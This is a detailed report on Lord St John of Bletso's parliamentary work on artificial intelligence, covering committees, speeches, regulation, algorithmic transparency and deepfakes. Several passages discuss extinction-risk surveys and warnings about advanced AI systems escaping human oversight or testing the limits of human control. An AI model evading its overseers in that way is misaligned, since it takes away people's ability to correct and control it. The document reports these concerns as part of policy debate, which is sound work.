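# Lord St John of Bletso's House of Lords contributions on AI and its risks

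## Who is Lord St John of Bletso, and what part did he play in the Lords' AI inquiry?

Lord St John of Bletso (Anthony St John, the 22nd baron) is a solicitor and businessman, born in 1957. He sat in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, for almost 48 years. From 2017 until he left in March 2026, he spoke and asked questions there about artificial intelligence (AI), on topics from the danger of very advanced systems to the prospects of British technology firms. His longest work on the subject was as a member of the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in 2017 and 2018.

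### Career and business interests

He grew up in South Africa and took his first degrees there, including one in law. The Org, a directory of company profiles, records that he qualified as a solicitor and then took a master's in shipping law at London University. From 1985 he worked in the City of London as an oil analyst, first at County NatWest Securities and then at Smith New Court, and he was later a consultant to Merrill Lynch until 2008. He also built up the British data-centre business of Globix, a Nasdaq-listed company, and ran its European arm. From 2004 to 2012 he chaired Spiritel, a telecoms company. He therefore came to AI with a business background, which included selling the kind of computing infrastructure it runs on.

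Lord St John inherited his barony, and with it a seat in the House of Lords, at 21. His membership dates from 8 June 1978, according to UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* page. The House of Lords Act 1999 removed most hereditary peers but let up to 92 stay as "excepted hereditary peers", and St John won election as one of them that November. He sat on the Information Committee from 2008 to 2013 and again in 2015–16, and on what is now the Communications and Digital Committee from 2009 to 2014. UK Parliament's *Lord St John of Bletso* page also lists him on the Library and Computers Sub-Committee from 1997 to 1999.

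Members of the Lords have to register their business interests. In late 2021, his long list included advisory posts with ROC Technologies (IT services) and Bell Integration (data centres), and a directorship of Choice International, a foreign-exchange and payments company in Mauritius. He also sat on the advisory boards of two blockchain companies, Shyft Network and Qredo. (A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, kept in many copies so that no single party can quietly change it.) None of the company descriptions in the list mentions AI.

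He then became a director of two Qredo bodies that provide secure custody of digital assets. Consolidate's *Lord St John of Bletso* page, which republishes the register, lists these directorships twice, under 9 May and 12 May 2023, and gives an end date, 20 May 2024, only for the first pair. If the second pair is a duplicate, as it appears to be, he left Qredo in May 2024. The page also lists a directorship of Kabili Holdings, which provides foreign-exchange and payment services, dated 18 March 2025.

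The register is a weaker guide to his last year in the House because members have not had to declare non-financial interests since April 2025, as *Behind closed doors* (Neilan and Riley, 2025) reported in The Observer. His seat on Qredo's advisory board had been a non-financial interest.

### What a crossbencher could do

St John was a crossbencher, a member who belongs to no party group, so he had no party whip telling him how to vote and no bloc of party votes to support his proposals. Parallel Parliament's *Lord St John of Bletso* page lists votes in 479 divisions and no legislation of his own.

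Select committees gave him more time on a subject than debates did, and they also take evidence and publish recommendations. Ministers must reply, within two months according to the House of Lords' *How can the UK be a winner in the new global space race?* (2025), but may reject every recommendation. For an oral question, a member asks, a minister answers, and others follow up for a few minutes, without a vote. This can put a minister's commitment or evasion on record in Hansard, the official report of what members say in Parliament. He could influence AI policy through these channels only by persuading others to act.

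### How he left the House

St John retired on 27 March 2026, after the House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026 became law but before it removed hereditary peers. This timing reconciles his retirement with summaries of his career that say the Act ended his membership. The bill finished its passage through the Lords on 10 March, and a contributor to *Forthcoming retirements* (2026), a thread on the Peerage News forum, noted on 15 March that his retirement had been announced the week before. The bill received royal assent on 18 March, but hereditary peers were excluded only when the parliamentary session ended on 29 April, according to UK Parliament's *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* (2026).

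He therefore left before the Act could remove him. The Lord Speaker's notice, in Westminster Brief's *Retirements of Members* (2026), lists his departure under the House of Lords Reform Act 2014, which lets any peer resign. His departure was legally voluntary and came 33 days before he would have lost his seat. He could have stayed longer only with a life peerage. The House of Lords Library counts 29 hereditary members who received one, and St John is not among them.

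Lord St John's last committee was on the UK's engagement with space. Westminster Brief's *The Space Economy (UK Engagement with Space Committee Report)* (2026) records that its chair, Baroness Ashton of Upholland, told the House he had hoped to make his farewell speech on the committee's report. The House did not debate the report until July 2026, too late for him to give the speech.

### The committee of 2017–18

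The Lords set up the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence at the end of June 2017 to study the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, chaired the thirteen-member committee, which included the sociologist Lord Giddens, the film producer Lord Puttnam, the science writer Viscount Ridley and the Bishop of Oxford. The committee issued a public call for evidence and questioned witnesses. It also visited DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in September and Cambridge and the BBC in November, and held a round table with small firms in December. St John asked a question about regulation in October 2017, while the inquiry was under way.

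The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* on 16 April 2018. The report is hopeful on the whole. The committee thought Britain could be among the world's leaders in AI, given its companies, its universities and its legal and financial strengths. It considered AI-specific regulation "not appropriate at this stage" and thought existing regulators were best placed to regulate AI in their own sectors, if they had the money and powers to do so.

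The committee proposed five principles for a shared ethical code instead of a law. AI should serve the common good. It should be intelligible and fair. It should not erode people's data rights or privacy. Every citizen should have a right to the education needed to flourish alongside it. Nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. The committee meant the code to provide some clarity immediately and to serve as a foundation for regulation if that later proved necessary.

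The members were firmer about transparency. They said companies had to make their systems easier to understand, and that if they failed, regulators might have to ban opaque technology from sensitive areas of life. The committee asked the government and the competition authority to review how far big technology companies were monopolising data, and asked the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, to clarify who is liable when an AI system causes harm. For industry, it proposed a growth fund to help small and medium-sized AI firms expand, doctoral places part-funded by the private sector, and more visas for people with AI skills. It also called for a global summit to agree international norms.

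The report contains little about extreme risk. The members discussed machines far more intelligent than people, and concluded that the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". This was a common view among policymakers in 2018.

Thirteen people agreed the report's text, and it does not show who argued for which sentence. The best evidence of St John's own position is his speech in the Lords debate on the report on 19 November 2018, which Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* page reproduces from Hansard. He told the House that in all his years there he had never sat on a select committee "so absorbing and stimulating". He ended by saying that he would "wholeheartedly embrace all the recommendations".

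The endorsement is weaker evidence of his views than it seems. It covers the growth fund, the five principles and the reliance on existing regulators, but he discussed none of these in the speech. Strictly, it does not cover the line about mundane risks, because that line is a judgement, not a recommendation. He spent most of the speech on the uses of AI, with passages on NHS data and jobs.

Where Lord St John went beyond the report, he discussed more applications of technology. He argued that the committee had left out farming, and described drones and field sensors feeding data to farmers. He also argued briefly for blockchain as "a transformational tool" that could give public bodies and companies more transparent and accountable databases. He asked for "privacy, ethics, transparency and good governance" as AI spread, but the main point of that sentence was that Britain should embrace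 the technology.

### The follow-up of October 2020

Lords committees set up for a single inquiry dissolve when they report, which makes it easy for a government to neglect their recommendations. In 2020 the Liaison Committee, which oversees the other Lords committees, tried to address this by calling witnesses back to ask what had happened since, starting with the AI inquiry. St John was one of the former members of the AI committee who joined the questioning on 14 October.

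The three witnesses were Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who had co-written a government-commissioned review of the AI industry; Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford; and Daniel Susskind, an Oxford economist who studies automation. According to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2020), St John told them he had no direct interests to declare, then said he was a director of Empati, a renewable-energy company, where he and his colleagues had been looking at how AI could be used against climate change. He asked whether Britain was an attractive place to learn about AI and work in it, what would get universities and industry to collaborate more, and how research centres could become more inclusive and better co-ordinated.

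Hall was upbeat, as foreign students were still arriving to study AI during the pandemic, even from China, and the main shortage was of people to teach them. She saw Brexit as a chance to redesign fees, because universities had until then charged doctoral students from the EU far less than those from elsewhere. To bring industry and universities closer, she wanted doctorates that people could do without leaving their jobs, supervised jointly by employer and university. She thought the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI and data science, could co-ordinate the universities.

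Wooldridge agreed that Britain remained extremely attractive, but he cautioned that leading researchers can work anywhere and earn an outstanding salary. He said Britain had won them over by being stable, liberal and open, and that this reputation had been badly damaged. The country must not send the message that "foreigners are not welcome", he said. "I totally agree with you," St John replied. He volunteered this view on a contentious subject, and it matched the committee's call for more visas. Susskind then discussed schools, and said he thought the curriculum conveyed none of the excitement at the frontier of the field.

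At the end, Clement-Jones asked for a one-word answer on whether the UK was as internationally competitive in AI as when the select committee had looked at it. Susskind and Wooldridge said no, and Hall said yes. The House of Lords Liaison Committee questioned ministers later that morning, and St John was again present.

### The speech of May 2022

The Liaison Committee published its follow-up report, *No Room for Complacency*, in December 2020, and the government replied in February 2021. The Lords did not debate the report until 25 May 2022. The government had published a National AI Strategy in September 2021, and St John's speech focused on whether it would be enough. He discussed how Britain could "retain" its position as a world leader, telling the House that he was stressing that word. He set aside the governance of AI, one of the strategy's three pillars. He said he had also meant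 to talk about bias in machine learning, but Lord Holmes of Richmond had already covered it.

He was more critical of the government than he had been in 2018. He agreed with Clement-Jones, who had complained that the government's pace, scale and ambition fell short of the challenge. He said the Turing Institute had attracted exceptional researchers, but that keeping them and recruiting more would take much more investment. He also worried that the strategy might not last. Ministers had conceived it during a pandemic, and a war, a financial crisis or a climate disaster could suddenly change a government's priorities. He asked what would keep the strategy relevant and a high priority.

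Lord St John's most developed argument in the speech, as Parallel Parliament reproduces it, concerns trust and trade. AI systems go on learning from new data, he argued, so a standard written for the current version may not fit later ones. But Britain wants to sell AI abroad, inside its products and services, and other countries will buy only what they find useful and trust. No country can create that trust alone, because it takes shared work on standards, research and regulation by governments, industry and universities. He therefore asked what ministers were doing to build international partnerships.

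The argument is sound but incomplete. It gives exporters their own reason to want safety standards, and it leads back to governance, which he had set aside. He asked whether AI could stay "safe and trusted" as its functions changed, but did not answer the question or say which standards he had in mind or who should enforce them. Later in the debate, Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat, credited him and Lord Bilimoria with "some of the more optimistic sides of what AI can deliver" (Parallel Parliament, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report) Debate*, 2022).

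Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay replied for the government, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)* (2022). He named St John once, saying he was right to focus on international dialogue. He said the UK was active on AI ethics and regulation at the Council of Europe, UNESCO and the OECD, and had helped to found the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. He also pointed to guidelines for buying AI responsibly, which Britain had developed with the World Economic Forum and which other countries could adapt. His reply addressed St John's point, but belonging to these bodies does not show that any foreign buyer trusts British AI more.

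Parkinson gave weaker answers to St John's other questions. Asked how the strategy would stay relevant through a crisis, he offered only an action plan, which would report on progress, and a white paper on governance due later that year. He conceded, in response to the charge of slowness, that there was "a huge amount more to do", but cited Britain's rank as third in the world for AI investment and insisted that "we are not complacent". Clement-Jones, closing the debate, complimented Parkinson on his elegance but said that members wanted "stronger meat in response on almost every occasion".

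## How dangerous did he think advanced AI was, and how did he want it regulated?

Lord St John did not think AI threatened human survival as long as it stayed narrow, and he wanted the government to regulate it lightly. He stated both views most fully in a short speech on 24 July 2023, in a Lords debate on advanced AI opened by Lord Ravensdale, a crossbench peer and engineer. ChatGPT had been released eight months earlier. That May, many leading AI scientists and company heads had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, quoted it in the debate.

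### The speech of July 2023

St John told peers that many people were alarmed at the speed of AI's arrival. He said Facebook had taken four and a half years to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT had taken two months. He was alarmed by a claim he had heard on a podcast, "The AI Dilemma", that half of leading AI researchers put the chance of human extinction through failure to control AI at 10% or more.

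In the next sentence he said he did not share "that alarmist approach". Parallel Parliament's *2 Lord St John of Bletso debates involving the Department for Science* (2024) reproduces the speech, including his brief explanation. He did not believe there was "an existential threat while the focus is on narrow AI", meaning AI built for a limited range of tasks. He said general AI, which could do most intellectual tasks a person can, "remains a theoretical concept". He then noted the growing calls for a moratorium on AI development, said he did not believe one was possible, and turned to regulation.

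### Where the extinction figure came from

"The AI Dilemma" was the work of Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who campaign on the social effects of technology. St John's description of the speakers as leading AI experts was generous. The figure came from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. The group ran the survey between June and August 2022 among people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. The 738 respondents were published researchers, but many would not have called themselves leading ones.

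AI Impacts asked some respondents for the probability that human inability to control future advanced AI would cause extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their median answer was 10%, so half of them said 10% or more, which is the figure the podcast gave. AI Impacts asked others for the probability of the same outcome from AI advances of any kind, and their median answer was 5%.

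Those two results are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI could cause extinction, so the broader question should have drawn the higher number. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* calls the result weird and suggests that it may have arisen because different people answered the two questions. The median answer to a third question, on the long-run effects of advanced AI, was a 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. 48% of respondents gave that outcome at least a 10% chance, and another 25% gave it zero.

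The figure St John repeated is therefore real, but it is the higher of two results and comes from only some of the 738. It also covers disempowerment, in which people might survive but lose control of their future. Sundin called the claim untrue in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and named Harris among those who had spread it.

AI Impacts' next survey, run later in 2023 with 2,778 respondents, makes that verdict look too harsh. This time the group used three versions of the extinction question, which its *FAQ* explains were assigned at random to see whether the wording changed the answers. The median answer to every version was 5% or 10%. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, so "half" is within the range, though near the top.

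Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argues that the larger survey may have leaned towards alarm. Random assignment answers part of that complaint by testing the effect of wording, but it cannot correct for who chose to reply. A larger sample also still measures opinions rather than the risk itself. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

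In the 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of something extremely bad. Some researchers still give estimates this high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. Hubinger, of the AI company Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade.

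St John did not object to the survey. He accepted the figure as he had heard it but disagreed with the researchers on other grounds.

### What his reassurance depended on

Those reasons do not answer the researchers' forecast. AI Impacts had asked about future advanced systems, and St John responded by describing present ones. A researcher could agree that narrow AI posed no existential threat and that nobody had yet built general AI, and still put the risk at 10%. To rebut the forecast, St John needed to argue that general AI would never come, was very far off, or would be easy to control, but he did not argue any of these.

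Even in 2023 it was doubtful that "the focus" was on narrow AI. OpenAI and DeepMind had both declared that they aimed to build general AI. ChatGPT, which St John had cited a minute earlier, could draft an essay, translate it and write a computer program, so it was hardly narrow. He was right that nobody had achieved general AI. But his two categories left out the wide range of systems between a tool for one job and a machine that can do nearly everything, and the leading systems were already in that range.

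By late 2026 the condition he set plainly no longer holds. A single leading model now writes software, solves mathematical problems and works through long tasks by itself. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told Axios that models "are getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". People can still dispute whether such systems count as general AI, because their abilities are uneven, but the systems are no longer narrow, and St John offered his reassurance only for narrow AI. This does not prove that the threat is real, but his speech no longer offers any argument against it.

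Other peers in the debate focused on how much could be lost. Ravensdale said there had been much hyperbole, but he compared AI with climate change, where economists justify large spending today by the small chance of a catastrophe. Fairfax asked whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers gave it a 5% chance of crashing. On that reasoning, the difference between the surveys' 5% and 10% figures hardly matters. St John did not say what probability he would consider low enough to ignore.

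Other peers shared his doubts. Lord Giddens, who had sat with him on the select committee, did not "wholly agree" that generative AI was an existential threat. Giddens gave a different reason, that science depends on social institutions which machines cannot simply replace. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the Communications and Digital Committee, warned against letting "scaremongering about the future" distract from present risks.

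### Whether a pause was possible, and whether he wanted one

St John gave the moratorium one sentence and did not explain why he thought it impossible. The usual reason is that each country or company fears its competitors will carry on if it stops. Ravensdale, closing the debate, endorsed another peer's description of this as a prisoner's dilemma between nations. This is a serious obstacle, but governments are partly responsible for it, because none will propose a pause if they all declare it impossible.

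He did not say whether a pause would be desirable, and someone can think a pause necessary but unachievable. His enthusiasm for AI in medicine, education and climate policy suggests that he would not have wanted to stop its development in general, but that is an inference, and it does not show what he thought of a narrower ban that spared those uses.

By early 2026 some peers were pressing the issue much harder. On 8 January Fairfax opened a debate on keeping advanced AI controllable, and called the advent of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability across most fields) "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He based his question on a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, about autonomous systems that might escape human oversight. Three weeks later Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer supported by the campaign group ControlAI,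 asked ministers what plans they had to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Unlike the general moratorium St John had dismissed, this one would leave most AI development alone. St John spoke in neither debate, though Parallel Parliament records him speaking about development aid on the day of Hunt's.

### From standards to a light touch

St John's interest in regulation went back to the select committee, which on 17 October 2017 heard from Alan Winfield, professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, and Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the standards arm of the IEEE, an international engineering body. St John noted that, in their recent report on the AI industry, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had seen no need for regulation. He asked both witnesses whether regulation was needed for AI to be developed and used ethically and, if so, what type.

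Winfield thought standards mattered more. He told the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that ethical principles shape technical standards, and the state then makes some of those standards compulsory. He wanted them to be compulsory for safety-critical systems, which could do serious harm if they failed. Earlier in the session, he had said that driverless cars should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder, and that accident investigators should have a legal right to see the data.

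Karachalios asked for more, including a legal requirement for human oversight of critical systems and of systems that influence public opinion. He said engineers should also regulate themselves by designing for people's dignity and privacy from the start. He argued that good regulation would help AI to spread, because people will not take up technology they distrust. When Viscount Ridley suggested that bad regulation could stifle innovation, Karachalios agreed at once.

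St John's follow-up was about a "hard approach" and a "soft approach". His example of the hard approach was the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. He had meant to ask about the soft approach before time ran short. Karachalios told him that the engineers were making the soft approach "before the hard approach comes". The exchange does not show which approach St John favoured. In its report, the committee opposed AI-specific regulation for the time being.

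In his May 2022 speech, St John doubted that standards could keep up with changing AI systems, and he raised the point again about the white paper on governance that ministers were then preparing. This objection is fair against a standard that fixes how one version of a system must perform, but much weaker against Winfield's example of a flight recorder, because a duty to keep records applies however often the manufacturer updates the software. St John attended the session where Winfield gave that example but did not take it up.

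The government published the white paper, a statement of proposed policy, in March 2023. It set out five principles for existing regulators to apply to AI in their own fields, without a new AI law. The government also promised central teams to watch for risks and support the regulators. In his July speech St John said that "DCMS appears to be taking a light touch in regulating AI, which I welcome". He named the wrong department, as responsibility for AI had moved in February from DCMS, the culture department, to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

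He wanted regulators to work together on the biggest problems, gather more evidence and case studies, and train their own staff in the new technology. He also called for government departments to "agree an AI strategy", although he had spoken at length on the National AI Strategy the year before. He may have meant a plan for the government's own use of AI, since he had just complained that the public sector was slow to use it.

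These were sensible requests, but he did not say who would make the regulators co-operate or who would pay for the training. A deeper problem is that leaving AI to existing regulators works best when each system has one main use, because a medical regulator can then judge a medical tool and a financial regulator a lending tool. No single regulator covers all the uses of a general-purpose model, and if building the model is itself dangerous, a regulator that waits until it is used may act too late. St John's preference for a light touch therefore depended on AI staying narrow, as did his reassurance about extinction.

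Viscount Camrose, replying for the government, named St John once, as one of two peers who had raised the need for better evidence on trustworthy AI (Parallel Parliament, 2023). He addressed St John's other points without naming him. Camrose accepted that regulators needed training and co-ordination, and said the central teams would support them. He also promised a regulatory "sandbox", in which firms try out products under a regulator's supervision.

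The minister was more cautious than St John on extreme risk. He said the government needed to carefully consider the possibility of "super-intelligence putting humanity in danger", though it was hard to measure. The central teams would monitor existential risks, and a new taskforce on the most capable models had £100 million of initial funding. He called the white paper a first step and said ministers were "unafraid to take further steps if needed".

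One such step was an international summit on AI safety, which the government held at Bletchley Park that November. Another opportunity came from Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had also sat on the select committee. His Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill would have created an AI authority to look for gaps across all the existing regulators, and given the white paper's principles legal force. Holmes gave the example of a job applicant whom an AI system wrongly rejects, and who has no obvious regulator to complain to. Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024) also records Lord Thomas of Cwmgiedd, a crossbencher who disliked vast statutory regulators, telling the House that it could not leave the current system in place.

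The listings include no speech by St John on either the summit or the bill. Parallel Parliament's list of his debates with the science department, which runs to early November 2024, has only two entries, the July 2023 debate and one on science and the economy. UK Parliament's list of the 21 speakers at the bill's second reading on 22 March 2024 does not include him. The bill would have been a good test of his position, because it offered the co-ordination he had asked for, but through the kind of law that light-touch regulation avoids.

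The light-touch approach continued under the next government. Ministers had conceded in February 2024 that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country". Labour won the election that July after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. But in January 2026 Lord Clement-Jones complained that the new government had still not published even a consultation.

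### Two late questions to ministers

St John's next question about governing AI came on 14 January 2025, when ministers reported to the Lords on economic talks that the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had concluded in Beijing three days earlier. St John asked what bilateral agreements on AI governance were under discussion. Lord Livermore, the Treasury minister, called it "a very good question", apologised that it was the first he could not answer, and promised to write, according to Parallel Parliament's *UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue Debate* (2025).

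The letter came within a fortnight, with the year misprinted as 2024. Livermore (2025), in *FST letter on AI governance*, told him about Britain's AI Safety Institute and its agreement with its American counterpart, the Bletchley Declaration, a forthcoming summit in Paris and a Council of Europe convention. Livermore named no agreement with China, in force or under discussion. He also did not mention that China was one of the 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, although this was the closest he had to an answer.

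British and Chinese officials did meet to discuss AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025 (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They met again a year later and agreed to co-operate more closely on governance, according to MLex's *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026). Nothing connects these meetings to St John's question, but he had asked about a channel that the two governments later used. Dialogue with China was also a more practical approach to international control than the moratorium he had mentioned, since any pause would need China's agreement.

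His last question on advanced AI came on 26 January 2026, after Hunt had asked about superintelligence at question time. St John asked what economic and labour-market risks came with superintelligent AI, "as distinct from generative AI". Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, was already used in offices, and ministers had standard answers about retraining. The distinction was a good one because a machine that outperformed people at most kinds of work would raise a harder problem: retrained workers might have no better job to move to.

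St John had asked about work, but the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, did not mention jobs or the economy in her reply. She said there was much debate about the path and pace of AI development, and that the AI Security Institute, the renamed safety institute, had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months. As an example of the institute's research, she said it tracked capabilities "that would test the limits of human control", a danger St John had played down in 2023. He had no second turn in which to press her on jobs or on human control. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord St John of Bletso and Baroness Lloyd* (2026) has the whole exchange. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) wrongly attributes his question to her and her answer to him.

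## What did he say about algorithms, personal data and online harm?

In a short Lords debate opened by Lord Clement-Jones on 12 February 2020, Lord St John said public bodies should be open about the software that helps them make decisions about people, and should compensate anyone it wrongly harmed. This was his most detailed speech on AI policy, and in it he asked for more rules than his later preference for light-touch regulation would suggest.

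Lord Clement-Jones told peers that some 140 of 408 councils used privately developed risk-assessment tools, particularly to decide who could claim benefits and how much (Parallel Parliament, 2020). Durham police had a tool to predict reoffending. St John said such tools were controversial because of bias, which he blamed largely on the data that developers chose. He called for "a defined code of standards" for the public sector (Parallel Parliament's *Algorithms*, 2020).

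### A code for public-sector algorithms

Most of the code he described came from Nesta, an innovation charity. Trendall (2018), in *Nesta proposes public sector code of conduct for AI decision making*, lists ten principles drafted by Nesta's Eddie Copeland, and St John used five of them. He also took up Copeland's two examples of life-changing decisions, council housing and probation. (St John spoke of a prisoner denied probation, but a prisoner seeking early release applies for parole.)

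His proposal on officials' discretion has a different source, Oswald (2018), *Algorithm-assisted decision-making in the public sector*, a legal article on how old rules about state power apply to new software. The proposal follows a principle in the article almost word for word, though St John did not name Oswald.

St John's code would have required a council that used software to score housing applicants to give its staff a description of the algorithm's function, objectives and intended impact. If the council refused someone a home, a housing officer could then see that the supplier had built the tool to predict rent arrears, not to measure need. The council would also have had to disclose the data behind the algorithm. If the developers had trained the software on past decisions that favoured some ethnic groups, it would probably have favoured those groups too.

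Auditors would get a sandbox, an identical copy of the software kept separate from the live system. They could enter the woman's application, change only her ethnicity or postcode, and see whether her score changed. They would not need to understand the code.

The council would tell the woman that it had used an algorithm. The officer could consider something the algorithm had missed, such as a violent former partner living nearby, or decide that the algorithm did not suit her case. If somebody proved that the algorithm's mistake had harmed her, an insurance scheme would compensate her. Nesta had proposed insurance only for high-risk uses, but St John left out that limit.

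The woman would struggle to prove anything, however, because she would know that software was involved but not why it had given her a low score. Clement-Jones had just reminded peers that a Commons committee wanted a legally enforceable right to an explanation, but St John did not ask for that or for a right of appeal.

It is also unclear what would count as a mistake. Oswald discusses the difficulty of applying predictions about groups to individuals. A tool may correctly predict that one in five people with the woman's history will fall behind on rent, even though she would always have paid. The prisoner is worse off because, if a high risk score keeps him in jail, he can never show that he would not have reoffended.

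The officer's discretion would not help much if busy staff simply followed the score. An auditor who tested only the software would miss this, because the fault would lie in how staff used it. St John did not mention two other Nesta principles that would have helped. One made a named senior member of staff responsible for decisions, and the other required public bodies to evaluate their algorithms' effects and publish the results.

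Nesta's *20 questions for public sector use of algorithmic decision making* explains that Copeland had already revised the principles into a list of questions, after some critics thought them too weak and others thought they would stop public bodies from trying AI at all. Copeland acknowledged that nobody may be able to check code that keeps changing with live data, which is also a problem for a test copy.

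Another critic, Tom Forth, asked why the same demands should not apply to human decisions. Copeland called this a fair challenge, but replied that software can repeat an error on a massive scale and that people feel they can hold a human decision-maker to account. His reply justifies extra rules for algorithms, but St John's code would not have addressed prejudice in an officer who made decisions without an algorithm.

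### What the government did

Baroness Barran, replying for the government, understood St John to be asking for a duty on public bodies to declare where they use algorithms. She hoped the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body, would consider this, according to Parallel Parliament. She did not mention test copies or insurance.

The government later adopted something close to his first proposal. In November 2021 it published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public bodies to explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. These records are public, whereas Nesta's description was for staff. Few bodies filled one in until the government announced in February 2024 that central departments would be required to. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records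 that May, 53 of them from the previous 12 months. The total reached 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*.

The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages councils to publish these records but does not oblige them to, so the publication requirement does not cover St John's housing example. It should cover a Ministry of Justice tool for assessing prisoners, though departments can withhold details that might prejudice law enforcement. Publishing even a complete record does not notify the person concerned, who has to know that it exists and look it up.

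Parliament has also changed the law on automated decisions, through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The old rule, which came from EU data protection law, generally banned significant decisions by software alone. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the new rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as more permissive and based on safeguards. An organisation must now tell people about such a decision and let them put their case, get a human to intervene and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which matters in housing because applicants often submit medical evidence.

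The right to contest a decision goes further than St John had asked for. But these safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. If a housing officer properly considers the woman's score and then refuses her, she cannot rely on the safeguards. Clement-Jones had warned of this gap in the 2020 debate, saying that few highly significant decisions were fully automated.

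The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement. The data protection regulator began consulting on guidance in March 2026. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), written for London's local authorities, says human review must be more than token. It adds that other laws will often require transparency and human review even where these safeguards do not apply.

The prisoner has weaker protection because the authorities can set the safeguards aside to avoid prejudicing the enforcement of a criminal penalty, provided a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. Neither the Act's rules on automated decisions nor the transparency standard created the insurance scheme St John wanted.

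### Joining up NHS data

In his November 2018 speech on the select committee's report, St John complained that the NHS had no centralised database and kept most of its data in "unrelated silos". He hoped AI would detect disease earlier, help patients manage chronic conditions and speed up drug discovery. He also expected machine learning to cut back-office costs by replacing manual data processing. He argued that all this required "greater visibility and consolidation" of data.

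In the same speech, he asked for strict data privacy and warned about criminal misuse and breaches of public trust. Strict privacy conflicts with combining data, as he partly recognised when he said that isolating data had historically made sense as a security measure. A thief who breaks into a central database could get everyone's records instead of just one hospital's.

The conflict is manageable, but that depends on how access to NHS records is arranged. The NHS could copy all its records into one place, or it could leave them where they are and let approved researchers run analyses across them, which exposes less data. St John did not say which he preferred, who should control access, or whether patients could opt out. Public trust was already fragile. Nesta cites care.data, an abandoned scheme to gather GP records centrally, as a case where the public sector misjudged public opinion.

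### Falsehood and censorship online

St John discussed social media on 10 December 2021, in a debate on freedom of speech opened by the Archbishop of Canterbury. He accused digital companies of letting false information affect "real political outcomes" and of censoring as they pleased, "often doing so unevenly and unfairly". His example was Facebook, whose rules he said tended to favour elites and governments over grassroots activity and racial minorities (Parallel Parliament).

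These complaints call for different remedies, since a platform that removes more falsehoods will also remove more speech. They are compatible if the real objection is to arbitrary power, which platforms could limit by publishing clear rules, applying them to everyone and hearing appeals. St John may have meant something like this when he asked for "a level playing field where social media enterprises are held to account". But he asked whether self-regulation was enough without answering the question. He wanted child pornography and hate speech regulated, which leaves out the hardest case, falsehoods that are legal to publish.

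He also suggested that the data scientists who designed Twitter's algorithms might have a political or social agenda. He offered no evidence for this, and an algorithm that promotes whatever holds people's attention can spread falsehoods without anyone intending it. St John made a better argument along these lines three years later.

### Deepfakes

On 13 December 2024 the Lords debated a bill from Baroness Owen of Alderley Edge, a Conservative, on sexually explicit images made without consent. It was already illegal to share a sexual deepfake, or threaten to, but not to create one. Owen wanted to make it an offence to create one or ask someone else to, whatever the motive, and to let courts order the images deleted. She told peers that one new app had processed 600,000 images in its first three weeks.

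St John supported the bill "wholeheartedly". He recalled that few members of the 2017 select committee had foreseen how far AI would affect daily life. He said legislation was not enough and asked for more public awareness, better detection technology and help for victims like the support banks give scam victims. His strongest point was that platforms had an incentive to allow harmful deepfakes because heavy traffic brought in advertising revenue.

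He then misdescribed the bill, saying it went a long way to impose "severe penalties for failing to adopt robust technology solutions", which would penalise companies. According to Owen in Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]* (2024), the bill created offences for people who take, create or solicit images. Baroness Morgan of Cotes had said earlier in the debate that platforms needed separate action.

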